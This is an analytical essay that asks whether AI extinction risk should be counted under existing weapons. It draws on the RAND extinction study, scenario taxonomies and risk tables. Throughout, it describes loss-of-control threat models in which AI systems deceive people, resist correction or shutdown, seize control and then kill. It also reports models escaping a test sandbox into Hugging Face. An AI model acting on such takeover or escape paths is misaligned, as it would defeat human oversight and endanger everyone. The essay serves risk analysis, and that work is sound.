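# Whether an AI catastrophe would have to use existing weapons, and whether its risk should be counted under them

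## The argument and the terms it uses

People who study threats to humanity as a whole usually sort them by source, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and climate change. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now commonly listed as a separate source. It is hard to fit into such a list because an AI system is software, which has to work through something else to kill people, whereas a nuclear war kills with nuclear weapons and a pandemic kills with a pathogen. Some writers infer that the danger of mass death from AI is just the danger from weapons that already exist, and that guarding those weapons is the best way to reduce it.

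Noahpinion's *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), an essay by the economics writer Noah Smith, quotes a scenario in which AI systems cause a pandemic. They steal money from a bank, pose as a university or a research group, and get an unsuspecting laboratory to build a bacterium, which a paid helper then releases. Months later, half of humanity is dead. An epidemiologist could fairly call this a biological catastrophe because its instrument, the physical means by which it did its damage, was a bacterium. An AI researcher could also fairly call it an AI catastrophe because AI systems were its initiator. The initiator is whatever starts the chain of events, whether a person, a state, an AI system or a malfunction.

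The description people adopt matters for both risk estimates and spending. Anyone who publishes a separate probability for each source of catastrophe has to decide where to count this pandemic, and that choice changes how dangerous AI looks compared with biology. A government with a fixed budget could pay for checks on who orders synthetic DNA, or for research on keeping AI systems under human control, and labelling the pandemic "biological" seems to favour the checks.

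### Three premises and two conclusions

The argument for treating AI's risk as part of the risk from existing weapons rests on three premises.

- **The route premise.** AI could kill at scale only through pathogens, nuclear weapons or attacks on infrastructure.
- **The counting premise.** If a risk works only through a given weapon, analysts should count it under that weapon.
- **The chokepoint premise.** The best way to reduce such a risk is to guard access to the weapon.

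"Infrastructure" here means the systems that keep people alive, such as power, water and food supply, and "weapon" is used loosely to include an attack on them. A chokepoint is a step that an attack must go through and at which somebody can stop it, such as ordering synthetic DNA or authorising a nuclear launch.

The argument is supposed to support two conclusions. The first is that AI's risk of mass killing should be counted under the entries for pathogens, nuclear weapons and infrastructure, with no separate entry for AI. The second is that money and work meant to reduce that risk should go to guarding the weapons ahead of work on AI itself.

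The conclusion about the record depends on the route premise and the counting premise. The route premise is that every path from AI to mass killing runs through something on the list. The counting premise is that each path is counted under the instrument it uses. Together, they leave nothing to count under AI. The conclusion does not depend on the chokepoint premise, so it would follow even if nobody knew how to keep a pathogen out of the wrong hands.

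The conclusion about effort needs the route premise and the chokepoint premise, but not the counting premise. Even if every analyst recorded the pandemic under AI, checking DNA orders might still have been the best way to prevent it. So a person can accept either conclusion and reject the other. A statistician might count the pandemic under biology and also think that the cheapest way to stop it would have been to test the AI system before its release. Counting a risk under biology does not by itself imply that biologists should deal with it. That would require a further premise, that money should go to the field a risk is counted under, and the argument does not contain it.

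Both conclusions depend on the route premise, that an AI catastrophe would have to use existing weapons, so both apply to less of the risk if that premise is partly wrong. If some other means of killing accounted for a tenth of the danger from AI, the argument would cover at most the remaining nine tenths.

The premises are also different kinds of claim, which affects how they can be tested. The route premise is a prediction about what AI systems will be able to do, and it could hold in one decade and fail in the next. The counting premise is a rule for keeping records, so no experiment could refute it, and people who argue about it have to ask what the records are for. The chokepoint premise is a comparison. It is true only if guarding the weapon does more good than the same effort would do elsewhere, such as in AI safety research.

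### Misuse, loss of control and accident

An AI system could enter the story of the pandemic in three ways.

Misuse is harm that people intend and carry out with the help of AI, whether the AI does a small part of the work or nearly all of it. In a later essay, Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, Smith imagines a terrorist who strips the safeguards from an advanced AI model and has it design a hundred viruses. The terrorist then has it write a program that breaks into automated laboratories, makes the viruses there and releases them. This is still misuse, even though software does almost everything, because a person wanted the deaths and started the work.

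Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual account of how this could happen. It is hard to specify exactly what people want from an AI system, so a system may end up with a different goal from the intended one. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, keeps that goal and gathers resources. It therefore has a reason to resist when people notice the mismatch and try to change it or switch it off. If it is also much more capable than they are, it may succeed. In the pandemic case, the AI system releases a pathogen without anyone asking it to, because fewer humans, or none, would suit its goal.

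An accident is harm that no person intended and no AI system was working towards, caused by a system that people could have stopped if they had seen the error in time. For example, laboratory software might label a live sample as dead, and a technician might then carry it out of the building. In the nuclear case, an automated strike system might behave in a way its builders did not expect. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, think such failures are more likely with flawed, not very intelligent AI than with superintelligent AI, which would outdo humans at almost any cognitive task.

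Writers draw these boundaries in different places, and they disagree most about accidents. Swoboda and colleagues group accidents with misuse as one pathway to extinction, and treat AI systems with goals opposed to human interests as another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 30 countries and international organisations support, instead groups unreliable systems with loss of control, under "malfunctions", and treats malicious use separately. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, object that the phrase "risks from AI" suggests a rogue machine and leaves out people who use AI maliciously, negligently or recklessly. Negligence is hard to place in either of the first two schemes, because a negligent laboratory director intends no harm but is more to blame than the word "accident" implies. Sienicki and Sienicki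 (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, have a separate category for failures of organisations, which would probably include this case, and another for competition that pushes developers to deploy systems too soon.

Competition over AI can also raise the danger without any AI system taking part in the attack. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes an AI arms race between two nuclear states that becomes military and makes a nuclear first strike more likely. People might order the strike and carry it out with missiles, but AI would still be a risk factor, meaning something that makes catastrophes from other sources more likely or worse.

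Misuse, loss of control and accident describe how a catastrophe began. The counting premise puts a pandemic under biology whether a terrorist, a rogue AI system or a mislabelled sample started it.

### Existential catastrophe

Much of the debate concerns events worse than the death of billions, called existential catastrophes, which destroy humanity's long-term potential. Ord (2020) distinguishes three forms in *The precipice*, the source of much of the current vocabulary. In extinction, no humans remain. In unrecoverable collapse, humans remain but civilisation is gone for good. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation survives "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

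These outcomes differ from other disasters because they are permanent. EA Forum's *Existential catastrophe* explains that a collapse must be both global and irreversible to qualify. If a pandemic killed four billion people and the other four billion rebuilt over the following centuries, it would be the worst event in history, but it would be a global catastrophe rather than an existential one.

Some writers use "existential risk" more narrowly. An older definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, covers the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. *Extinction of the human species* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites that definition but, as a review of extinction, covers only the scenarios that bear on it. Swoboda and colleagues propose that the term should mainly mean the risk of extinction,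 because the public argument about AI is mostly about that. The choice of definition matters here because all three premises are about killing. Sienicki and Sienicki list permanent disempowerment, in which humans collectively lose the ability to shape their future, alongside extinction and irreversible collapse. If that can happen without mass death, the argument as it stands does not cover it.

### Risk tables

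A risk table, or risk budget, is a published list that gives each source of catastrophe its own probability. Ord's is among the most cited. It gives his personal estimates of the chance that each source will lead to existential catastrophe within the next hundred years: about 1 in 10 for unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones), about 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and for climate change. These figures are rough, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that they are meant to show the right order of magnitude. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reprints several of them as chances of human extinction, which is a narrower category than existential catastrophe.

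Suppose, for illustration, that half of the 1 in 10 risk for AI comes from cases in which an AI system uses a pathogen, and that the figure for engineered pandemics does not already include them. Under the counting premise, those cases would move to engineered pandemics, which would cut the AI figure from 10% to 5% and raise the pandemic figure from about 3.3% to about 8.3%. Engineered pandemics would then top the table, but the total risk would be the same.

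Some authors instead count catastrophes involving existing weapons under AI. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 entry in an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, assumes that artificial general intelligence (AI that performs well across a wide range of tasks, as humans do) arrives by 2070, and puts the chance of a related existential catastrophe at about 12%. Around half of that risk comes from loss of control. The rest comes from everything else, including nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that AI makes more likely or worse. If an AI system with goals of its own helped to bring about a nuclear war, the war would count as loss of control. Counting catastrophes by the weapon used would therefore remove cases from both halves.

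AI Impacts, a research group, lists a different argument for counting the risk under AI. The argument is that some technologies other than AI would endanger humanity if anyone developed them, that AI will speed up their development and put them within reach of more people, and that developing AI is therefore itself an existential risk. This starts from much the same fact as the counting premise, that other technologies would do the damage, but reaches the opposite conclusion about where to count the risk.

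### Who holds which premise

Richards and colleagues, writing in the magazine *Noema* in 2023, come close to the route premise when they say that AI cannot physically hunt people but could in theory kill large numbers with weapons of mass destruction. They also hold a form of the chokepoint premise, since they find "checkpoints" for human intervention on every path to extinction. They make no claim about whether AI risk should be counted under existing weapons, but they treat it as a separate risk when they rank extinction by AI below nuclear war and pandemics as a priority.

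Vermeer (2025), in the Scientific American essay *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, describes a study at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that works on national security. The team used something like the route premise as a method, asking how AI might exploit nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. Vermeer partly accepts the chokepoint premise, recommending fewer warheads, limits on chemicals that heat the planet and better pandemic surveillance, but also supports investment in AI safety research. The essay does not include the counting premise either.

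Smith's 2023 essay is the most direct about where effort should go. Smith lists ways humanity could die within a fairly short time, including nuclear war, bioweapons and extermination by robots, and finds no plausible way for a language model to cause any of them. Smith then advises making the control of dangerous weapons robust against human error and madness instead of trying to slow AI down. The argument in effect combines a route premise, with a longer list of routes, and a chokepoint premise. Smith applies both only to language models and allows that a more general AI might kill everyone. By 2026 Smith was more worried and had added starvation after a failure of farm software to the list.

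The full argument, with all three premises and both conclusions, is therefore a reconstruction. Swoboda and colleagues treated the *Noema* essay similarly, rebuilding a case about checkpoints premise by premise without claiming that any one author accepts every step. Richards and colleagues, Vermeer and Smith all leave out the counting premise, and without it their essays support at most the conclusion about effort.

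## Whether AI could kill at scale only with existing weapons

The route premise is a claim about every path from AI to mass death, and few people have worked through even one path in detail. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, complains that writers mostly discuss extinction by AI in vague terms, without tracing the steps from today's systems to a catastrophe. One exception is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, May 2025), the RAND study behind Vermeer's essay. Its three scenarios use nuclear weapons, pathogens and the deliberate heating of the planet. One of the results counts against the route premise, though the results as a whole might seem to support it.

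### The RAND study

The team was a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. As Vermeer recounts in Scientific American, their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat" to humanity. They reasoned that humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for AI to kill them all with any tool it might have. One sound scenario would disprove the hypothesis, but it had to end in the death of every human being, not just the collapse of society. The team asked only whether an AI system could succeed in killing everyone, and set aside whether it would ever try.

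A RAND team judged nuclear weapons the least likely way for AI to wipe out humanity. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the team's report at length, gives three ways AI could lead to their use. A government could build AI models into its nuclear decision-making. AI could mislead the people who hold launch authority, either with messages about an adversary or with false technical data. Or it could gain control of nuclear systems without authorisation. The team thought that even if AI launched all of the 12,000 or more warheads that nine countries hold, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter (a long cooling caused by smoke from burning cities) would probably still leave survivors. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

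The team did not rule out extinction by engineered pathogens, but could not tell whether it was likely. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks even a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team judged that engineered pathogens could probably be almost 100% lethal, and that AI could help spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle would be people who cut themselves off once they saw what was happening. If one person in a thousand avoided infection, about 8 million would survive however deadly the disease was. To cause extinction, an AI system would have to reach those people and kill them some other way, while the infrastructure it ran on was shutting down for lack of staff.

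The team did not count ordinary climate change as an extinction threat, because people could move towards the poles. However, some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that releasing a smaller mass of these gases than the mass of plastic people make in a year could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat and a "potential falsification" of their hypothesis, but said it was unclear what AI would contribute.

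An AI system would need four things to succeed in any of the scenarios, according to the team:

- extinction as its objective;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants or the means of launching missiles;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not notice what it is doing;
- the ability to keep running with no humans to maintain it.

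The team thought that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, although Vermeer allows that a developer might unintentionally build a system with all four capabilities. The team also considered combinations in which, for example, a pathogen would not have to be quite as lethal because a nuclear attack followed it. A small group of survivors might also die out in the next natural disaster.

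This design suited the team's own hypothesis. One good scenario would refute the claim that there are none, so it made sense to start with three threats that people already regard as existential. Testing the route premise would need a wider search, because examining three routes, however carefully, cannot show that there is no fourth, and the team did not look for one. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit organisation, made this objection in a 2025 reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, arguing that RAND had given no reason why an advanced AI system should keep to those three fields.

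The heating scenario is a more specific problem for the premise. It is the only one of the three that the team called a true extinction threat, and it involves no pathogen, nuclear weapon or attack on infrastructure. The gases are industrial chemicals that no state keeps in an arsenal. The scenario is fairly weak as a story about AI, since somebody would have to hide an enormous manufacturing effort from the rest of the world, and the team could not say how AI would help. But it still shows that the list of means is incomplete.

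### Drones and farmland

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) contains five short stories in which AI kills everyone, written for people who ask how it possibly could. The paper sorts the stories by whether anybody meant to kill and, if so, whether it was a state, an institution, an individual or an AI system. Every possible case falls into one of these categories. The categories don't cover the means of killing, but the stories do, and few of them use the weapons on the premise's list.

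| Who means to kill | How most people die | On the premise's list? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Starvation and other side effects of an economy run by and for machines | No, unless giving up farming counts as an attack on infrastructure |
| States | A drone war that escalates automatically | No |
| A robotics company | Pathogens | Yes |
| Small groups with AI assistants | Coordinated attacks of an unspecified kind, and the conflicts that follow | Unclear |
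| AI systems | A world war, after which machines harvest the survivors and other living things for materials and fuel | No |

In the drone story, states hand their border defences to fleets of tens of millions of drones. Leaders who want to look tough write strict "red lines" into the software. When one side crosses a line, the other side's fleet attacks at once, and that counterattack crosses another line. Leaders who try to stop the process look weak at home. The drones can keep fighting even as the people they were defending die out. Critch and Tsimerman class this as intentional because the states meant to kill some people, though not everyone.

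Smith's 2023 list of ways humanity could die already included killer robots. The AI researcher Stuart Russell expects real ones to be small, airborne and in swarms, according to Briefly's *Will AI really destroy humanity?*, a news-agency story. In the same story, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots says the science-fiction version is unlikely for decades, if ever, but warns against letting machines make life-and-death decisions.

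Armed drones exist, so the uncertainty is about scale. Nobody has fought a war with tens of millions of autonomous drones, and the scenario also requires mines and factories that run with little human labour. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor*, a scholarly chapter on global catastrophic risk, treats as an open question whether military AI could be such a risk in its own right or would only add to existing military risks, above all nuclear ones. If it can only add to them, the drone war is not a counterexample to the route premise.

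The story in which nobody means to kill is further from anything on the list. Robots take over almost all paid work and become most of the world's producers and consumers. In some countries they win legal rights and run for office. Covering farmland with solar panels and other equipment for machines becomes more profitable than growing food, so region after region gives up agriculture. People protest, but they have lost their economic and political power, and machines kill those who turn violent. Within a few years of the end of farming, most of the remaining humans have starved or died of other side effects, including, in some regions, pollution that doesn't harm machines.

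In this scenario, farmland goes to a more profitable use, as when a field near a growing town becomes a car park, without anyone attacking the food supply. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a researcher who has worked on such gradual processes argues that they could end in extinction, as could a sudden "rogue AI" event.

The evidence for the farmland story is thin. Critch and Tsimerman offer their stories as possibilities to avoid, without attaching probabilities to them. The farmland story requires robots that can do nearly every job, legal systems that give them rights, and governments that let their own citizens starve. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that each step in such a chain needs its own argument, and that evidence for one step does not support the whole. A shift of income from workers to the owners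 of machines would be evidence for an early step, but very little evidence that famine would follow.

### New technology

AI systems might also invent a weapon. Vermeer mentions people who are nearly certain that a superintelligence would take over the Earth with some novel technology, such as nanotechnology (engineering matter at the molecular scale), and wipe out humanity. The RAND team did not analyse this idea. The idea's best-known advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth.

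Yudkowsky argues that the outcome is much easier to predict than the route, just as a beginner playing a chess champion can be sure of losing without knowing the champion's moves. In his view, the argument does not depend on identifying the exact weapon, because a system much better than people at technology would find means that people have not thought of. The deaths could also be a side effect, as in his example of an AI system that builds so many fusion power plants that the oceans boil.

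Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, finds this kind of reasoning annoying. In the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?*, Walsh compares it to asking the family dog to imagine thermonuclear war. Walsh ranks death by some means that nobody has thought of as the least probable of five scenarios, which run from least to most probable and also, roughly, from vaguest to most precise. But vagueness does not make a scenario improbable. This one covers a great many possibilities, and every detail added to a prediction gives it another way to be wrong. Walsh's better reason for the ranking is that the scenario needs superintelligence, which may still be some distance away, though Walsh concedes that AI recently solved one of seven famous problems in mathematics and seems to be closing in on others.

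A mathematical proof takes only reasoning, however, whereas a new weapon also takes materials, experiments and factories. Walsh makes a similar objection to Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI system that turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips. Walsh thinks it confuses intelligence with power, since anyone who wanted to cover the planet with paperclip factories would need planning permission and would face lawsuits and protesters. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks speakers' opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, includes a sceptic's argument that the Earth does not have the energy and materials for such runaway growth. The need for planning permission would stop an AI system only while human institutions still worked, so Walsh's objection is strong against a sudden transformation of today's world but not against one that follows a loss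 of control.

History gives some support for expecting new means of killing. A list of the means of mass killing written in 1930 would have left out nuclear weapons, which were used fifteen years later. *Extinction of the human species* says that further breakthroughs are likely to make still more devastating weapons possible, with or without AI. This isn't evidence for nanotechnology in particular, but it is a reason to doubt that today's list of weapons will still be complete in a few decades, and therefore to doubt the premise that AI could kill at scale only with existing weapons.

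### Killing after control has been won

The Existential Risk Observatory's main objection to RAND is that its team assessed how hard it would be to kill everyone directly, whereas conquerors usually show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless and then rule. This objection does not depend on new technology. The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, after which the Netherlands surrendered. That was roughly one death for every 8,000 of the country's 9 million inhabitants. The Observatory argues that an AI system, or a group of people led by one, with that kind of power over the whole world could cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan" if that was its goal.

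The example is weaker than it looks because the ratio counts only the deaths in one air raid, which came on the fifth day of an invasion by a large army. The Dutch surrendered to the army as well as to the bombs, and the army then occupied the country. An AI system would need a substitute for that army, such as robots, hired people or human allies. The Observatory suggests that an AI might break into banks or cryptocurrency exchanges to pay people, and might manipulate the media so that few would resist, but admits that all this is speculative.

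A reader of the reply objected that it gave no concrete method, and that losing control to an AI system would not make it easier to wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons. The answer was that past genocides needed little technology, and that whoever holds power over a population can order one part of it to kill another, or have a few people build weapons under a false pretext, without needing to hurry.

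This answer deals with much of what RAND found difficult. In the pathogen scenario, the AI system has to hide its plans, strike everywhere at once and hunt down isolated survivors before its own power supply fails. An AI system that ruled for centuries could find isolated communities one at a time, and people could maintain the machines until robots were ready to replace them. In Critch and Tsimerman's last story, the AI systems win a war alongside human allies, keep the survivors comfortable, quietly build an economy that runs on robots, and only then kill everyone. Extinction would still have to be one of the system's goals, or at least an outcome its goals did not rule out.

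The argument depends on AI being able to gain control, which might happen with little or no killing. If it can, it would not need any particular weapon to kill at scale afterward. Rulers have killed people by shooting them, starving them and withholding medicine, and a regime that already controlled everything could choose among these methods.

### What experts listed in September 2026

Scenarios like these reached a much wider public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Journalists and academics then published lists of ways that might happen. Coxon himself offered little detail, and ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) quotes a post in which he conceded that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

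That article, which the Associated Press supplied, covers three scenarios: nuclear war, engineered disease and misalignment, in which AI models act without human authorisation or evade oversight. Nuclear war and engineered disease are means of killing, whereas misalignment is a possible cause, so a misaligned system might use either. The article cites RAND's view that strict safeguards prevent AI from causing nuclear weapons to be used "at present". This could change if governments put AI into their decision chains or if AI gained unauthorised access. The article also quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on an advisory council at OpenAI, who regards all such scenarios as science fiction that helps AI companies recruit.

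Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* starts with the fears that people will turn powerful AI into a weapon and that they will lose control of it. A rogue system could in theory develop biological or chemical weapons for others to use, cripple infrastructure with a huge cyberattack, or centralise power in a way that brings down civilisation. Most of this fits the route premise, but centralising power is not a weapon. Chemical weapons are missing from the premise's list but would be easy to add.

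Walsh's list is the most useful for testing the premise because it is ranked. Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* summarises its two entries on weapons, an engineered pandemic and a nuclear war, both of which Walsh considers more probable than paperclips or unknowable means. On pandemics, Walsh points to a Stanford University experiment that used AI to design 16 new viruses, but argues that biology sets a limit, because a disease that kills very quickly has less chance to spread. Covid-19 killed less than 1% of humanity. The nuclear war would start when AI got into command systems or fed false intelligence to a military. Those systems are supposed to be disconnected from the internet, but so were the Iranian centrifuges that the Stuxnet worm reached on a USB drive and disabled. Walsh also lists social disruption through misinformation, which again is not on the premise's list.

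*How AI Could Kill Us All* (Klare, 2026) begins with the loss of control. Its main evidence is an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which two of its models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. Klare takes this as a sign that AI systems will pursue interests of their own. But the models were working on a test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks, so the incident is better evidence of poor containment than of independent aims. It also doesn't show how such a system would kill anyone.

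Pathogens and nuclear war recur in these lists, and attacks on infrastructure appear too, so the route premise fairly describes what people worry about most. But every list that discusses means also includes something that is not a weapon. The lists are weak evidence about likelihood because they all came out within a few weeks of the same resignation and draw on much the same scenarios, and two of them rely on the RAND report or on published forecasts. If several writers mention pandemics, that shows that the idea is familiar, and no list could include a means that nobody had thought of.

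### What counts as an existing weapon

Whether the route premise is true depends on what "existing" means. If it means only the things listed in the premise (pathogens, nuclear weapons and attacks on infrastructure), the premise is a definite claim, and it has counterexamples. AI could kill at scale without any of these, through the gases in RAND's heating scenario, which can already be made, a famine in an economy run for machines, or a slow massacre by a regime that has already won. Some of these cases are improbable, but the premise is that AI *could* kill at scale *only* in certain ways, so a single possible exception makes it false.

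A defender can add to the list. Chemical weapons fit easily, since states have built them and tried to control them for over a century, and Swoboda and colleagues already name them beside biological weapons as a particular concern. Military drones could go on the list too. But a list that also covered industrial gases, the conversion of farmland and whatever a superintelligence might invent would amount to "any physical means".

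Read that way, the premise is certainly true, because nobody dies unless something physical happens to them. But that is true of everything else that kills people. Dictators kill through soldiers, prisons and hunger, and a nuclear war kills through heat, blast, radiation and failed harvests. People still list nuclear war as a danger of its own rather than counting it under fire or famine. If needing a physical means were a reason to drop AI from a list of dangers, it would be a reason to drop nuclear war too.

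An intermediate reading is that AI could kill only by means people already know about. This is a real prediction, because it rules out unknown technology while allowing for greenhouse gases, drones and famine. It could well be right for the next few years, but it gives little support to the argument that AI risk should be counted under existing weapons. A famine caused by land prices would involve no weapon to count it under, and no laboratory or launch site where guards could stop it.

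The evidence better supports the claim that AI would probably kill at scale with existing weapons than the claim that it could do so only with them. Pathogens, nuclear weapons and vulnerable power grids already exist, and a terrorist or an AI system could use them without first inventing anything or taking over the world. It is therefore reasonable to think that they account for most of the near-term danger of mass killing. Nobody has measured their share, which should shrink as AI systems get better at science and gain more control over the economy. Even if they account for most of the danger, an analyst would still have to record the rest somewhere.

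### Extinction and smaller death tolls

The answer also depends heavily on how many deaths count as killing "at scale". RAND set the bar at the death of everyone. Chin gives "several million fatalities" as an example of catastrophic harm, which is less than a thousandth of humanity. Many people would set the bar in between, such as at a tenth of humanity, or a little over 800 million deaths.

If a few thousand survivors could revive the species, then extinction means killing all but about one person in a million. Two of RAND's four capabilities, having extinction as an objective and being able to run without humans, matter mainly for killing the last survivors. Killing a tenth of humanity would require neither capability, nor would it require reaching remote communities. Terrorists using AI might do it, and so might a government that started a nuclear war because of a false warning. The RAND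 team ruled out accidents only as a cause of extinction.

A speaker in *Why They Disagree* argues that AI would not cause extinction because AI systems will depend on human infrastructure for a long time. If AI brought down civilisation, it would go down too, and some humans would survive. This may be right, but a system could still kill 800 million people before it stopped working.

The route premise is therefore most plausible for death tolls well short of extinction, where existing weapons are enough and an attacker has little reason to look for anything else. It is least plausible for extinction. RAND judged that nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone, and that pathogens would do so only if something else killed the survivors. Anyone who accepts both these findings and the route premise should think AI is unlikely to cause extinction. To consider extinction by AI likely, one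 has to expect it to come from a combination of methods, from something not on the list, or from a system that has already taken control.

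## What makes a catastrophe an AI catastrophe rather than a nuclear or biological one

Even if an AI system could cause a catastrophe only by using existing weapons, it wouldn't follow that a pandemic it started should be counted under biology. That depends on how we describe an event with several causes, and people can describe such an event in different ways without contradicting each other. A pathologist can attribute a death to a gunshot wound while a jury attributes it to murder, and both are right.

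### Initiator, instrument and outcome

A catastrophe can be named after what started it, what did the damage or how it ended. "AI" usually names the initiator, "nuclear" and "pandemic" usually name the instrument, and "extinction" names the outcome. These labels describe different aspects of an event, so all of them can apply to the same one. If an AI system started a pandemic, both AI and biology would be responsible, just as an arsonist and petrol can both be responsible for a house fire.

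A list of risks that names some by their instrument and others by their initiator will have overlapping entries, as would a library that shelved its books under "French", "hardback" and "Victorian". The counting premise avoids the overlap by giving the instrument precedence over the initiator, just as a librarian could put every hardback under "hardback". This rule is workable, but a catastrophe initiated by AI is still an AI catastrophe when it is counted under the weapon used.

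Few lists follow the rule consistently. Ord's table has separate entries for natural and engineered pandemics, although both kill with a pathogen and differ only in where the pathogen came from. If that difference justifies separate entries, then how a catastrophe starts can matter as well as the means. AI can also be the means, as when a person sends out a swarm of drones that choose their own targets.

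### Classifications with several axes

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) describes each catastrophe along three axes: the critical system that fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and how people fail to prevent or contain it. A critical system is anything, from the organs of the body to the food supply, that could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its present form if disturbed beyond some limit. Failures spread through air and water, transport and digital networks, or things that copy themselves, such as germs, computer worms and ideas.

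Each axis groups catastrophes differently. An asteroid strike, a supervolcano and a nuclear war have very different causes, but all three could block sunlight and ruin harvests, so food production that needs little sun would help in each case. A pandemic that began because a government neglected to monitor animal diseases might spread just like one that began with a laboratory leak, but preventing them would need different precautions. The scenarios that Avin and colleagues list still overlap, because a pathogen designed with AI might count as either weaponised AI or a bioengineered pathogen.

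*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides a catastrophe into three phases and matches each to a defence. Prevention addresses the origin, or how the catastrophe starts; response addresses the scaling, or how it becomes global; and resilience addresses the endgame, or how it reaches the last survivors. If terrorists release an engineered virus, the origin is "malicious", the scaling is "cascading" because the virus spreads in many small steps, and the endgame is "vector" because people carry the virus with them.

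Their two examples of nuclear war have different origins and endgames, which the label "nuclear" does not capture. In the first, the origin is an accident. A faulty warning system convinces a nuclear power that it is under attack, and it fires first. A nuclear winter then kills everyone, so the endgame is the loss of a habitable environment. In the second, the origin is a conflict, a conventional war that is deliberately escalated. Some people survive, but civilisation never recovers, and they die in a later disaster that an advanced society could easily have avoided. The endgame is therefore the loss of a capability. Both wars use the same weapons and scale in the same way, but better sensors might prevent the first and would do little to prevent the second.

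Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also classify a scenario in which an AI system wipes out humanity so that nobody can interfere with its goals. The scenario's origin is "unseen", meaning a small group of people set it off without knowing of the danger. It scales by "leverage", in one or a few very large steps, and its endgame is an "agency" risk, in which somebody or something deliberately tries to reach everyone. They don't mention a weapon. If the system used a pathogen, the scaling would change to "cascading" and the other two labels could stay the same.

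The three phases give a simple formula. Let *c* be the chance that a risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, *g* the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* the chance that the global catastrophe then causes extinction. The probability of extinction is

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*.

Consider two invented cases that involve the same pathogen. For a terrorist group, *c* is 2%, *g* is 50% and *e* is 1%, so *p* is 1 in 10,000. For an AI system, *c* is only 1% and *g* is again 50%, but *e* is 20% because the system keeps hunting survivors after the disease has run its course, so *p* is 1 in 1,000. A vaccine that halved *g* would halve *p* in both cases, which is a good reason to group them as pandemics. But *p* is ten times as high in the AI case because of who released the pathogen, and a single entry for engineered pandemics would hide that difference.

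Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, sort only catastrophes that involve AI. They classify them by how powerful the AI is and where agency lies, meaning roughly the capacity to act on goals. Agency may lie with people, the AI system, both, many interacting parties or nobody. They list the use of present-day AI in dangerous biotechnology under human "terror", and a system that kills people to dominate the world under AI with goals that conflict with human ones. Both are AI risks in this scheme, whatever the weapon. The two criteria serve a practical purpose, since the AI's power indicates how long people have to prepare, and the location of agency shows whether to aim prevention at scientists, states, society as a whole or the AI itself.

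### Sources of risk and risk factors

In a list with one entry per danger, a nuclear war that AI helped cause can still be counted under nuclear weapons if AI is treated as a risk factor that raises the figures in other entries. Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen treat AI this way in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, which traces paths from AI already in use to the established sources of existential risk. On two of these paths, AI adds to the danger without an AI system starting the killing. Software that recommends posts on social media can spread conspiracy theories about vaccines, which makes a pandemic harder to contain, and rivalry over AI can push states towards developing biological weapons.

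Artificial general intelligence with the wrong goals is also one of their sources. AI's two roles interact because a race over today's systems can tempt developers to skimp on safety, which raises the risk from later, more powerful systems.

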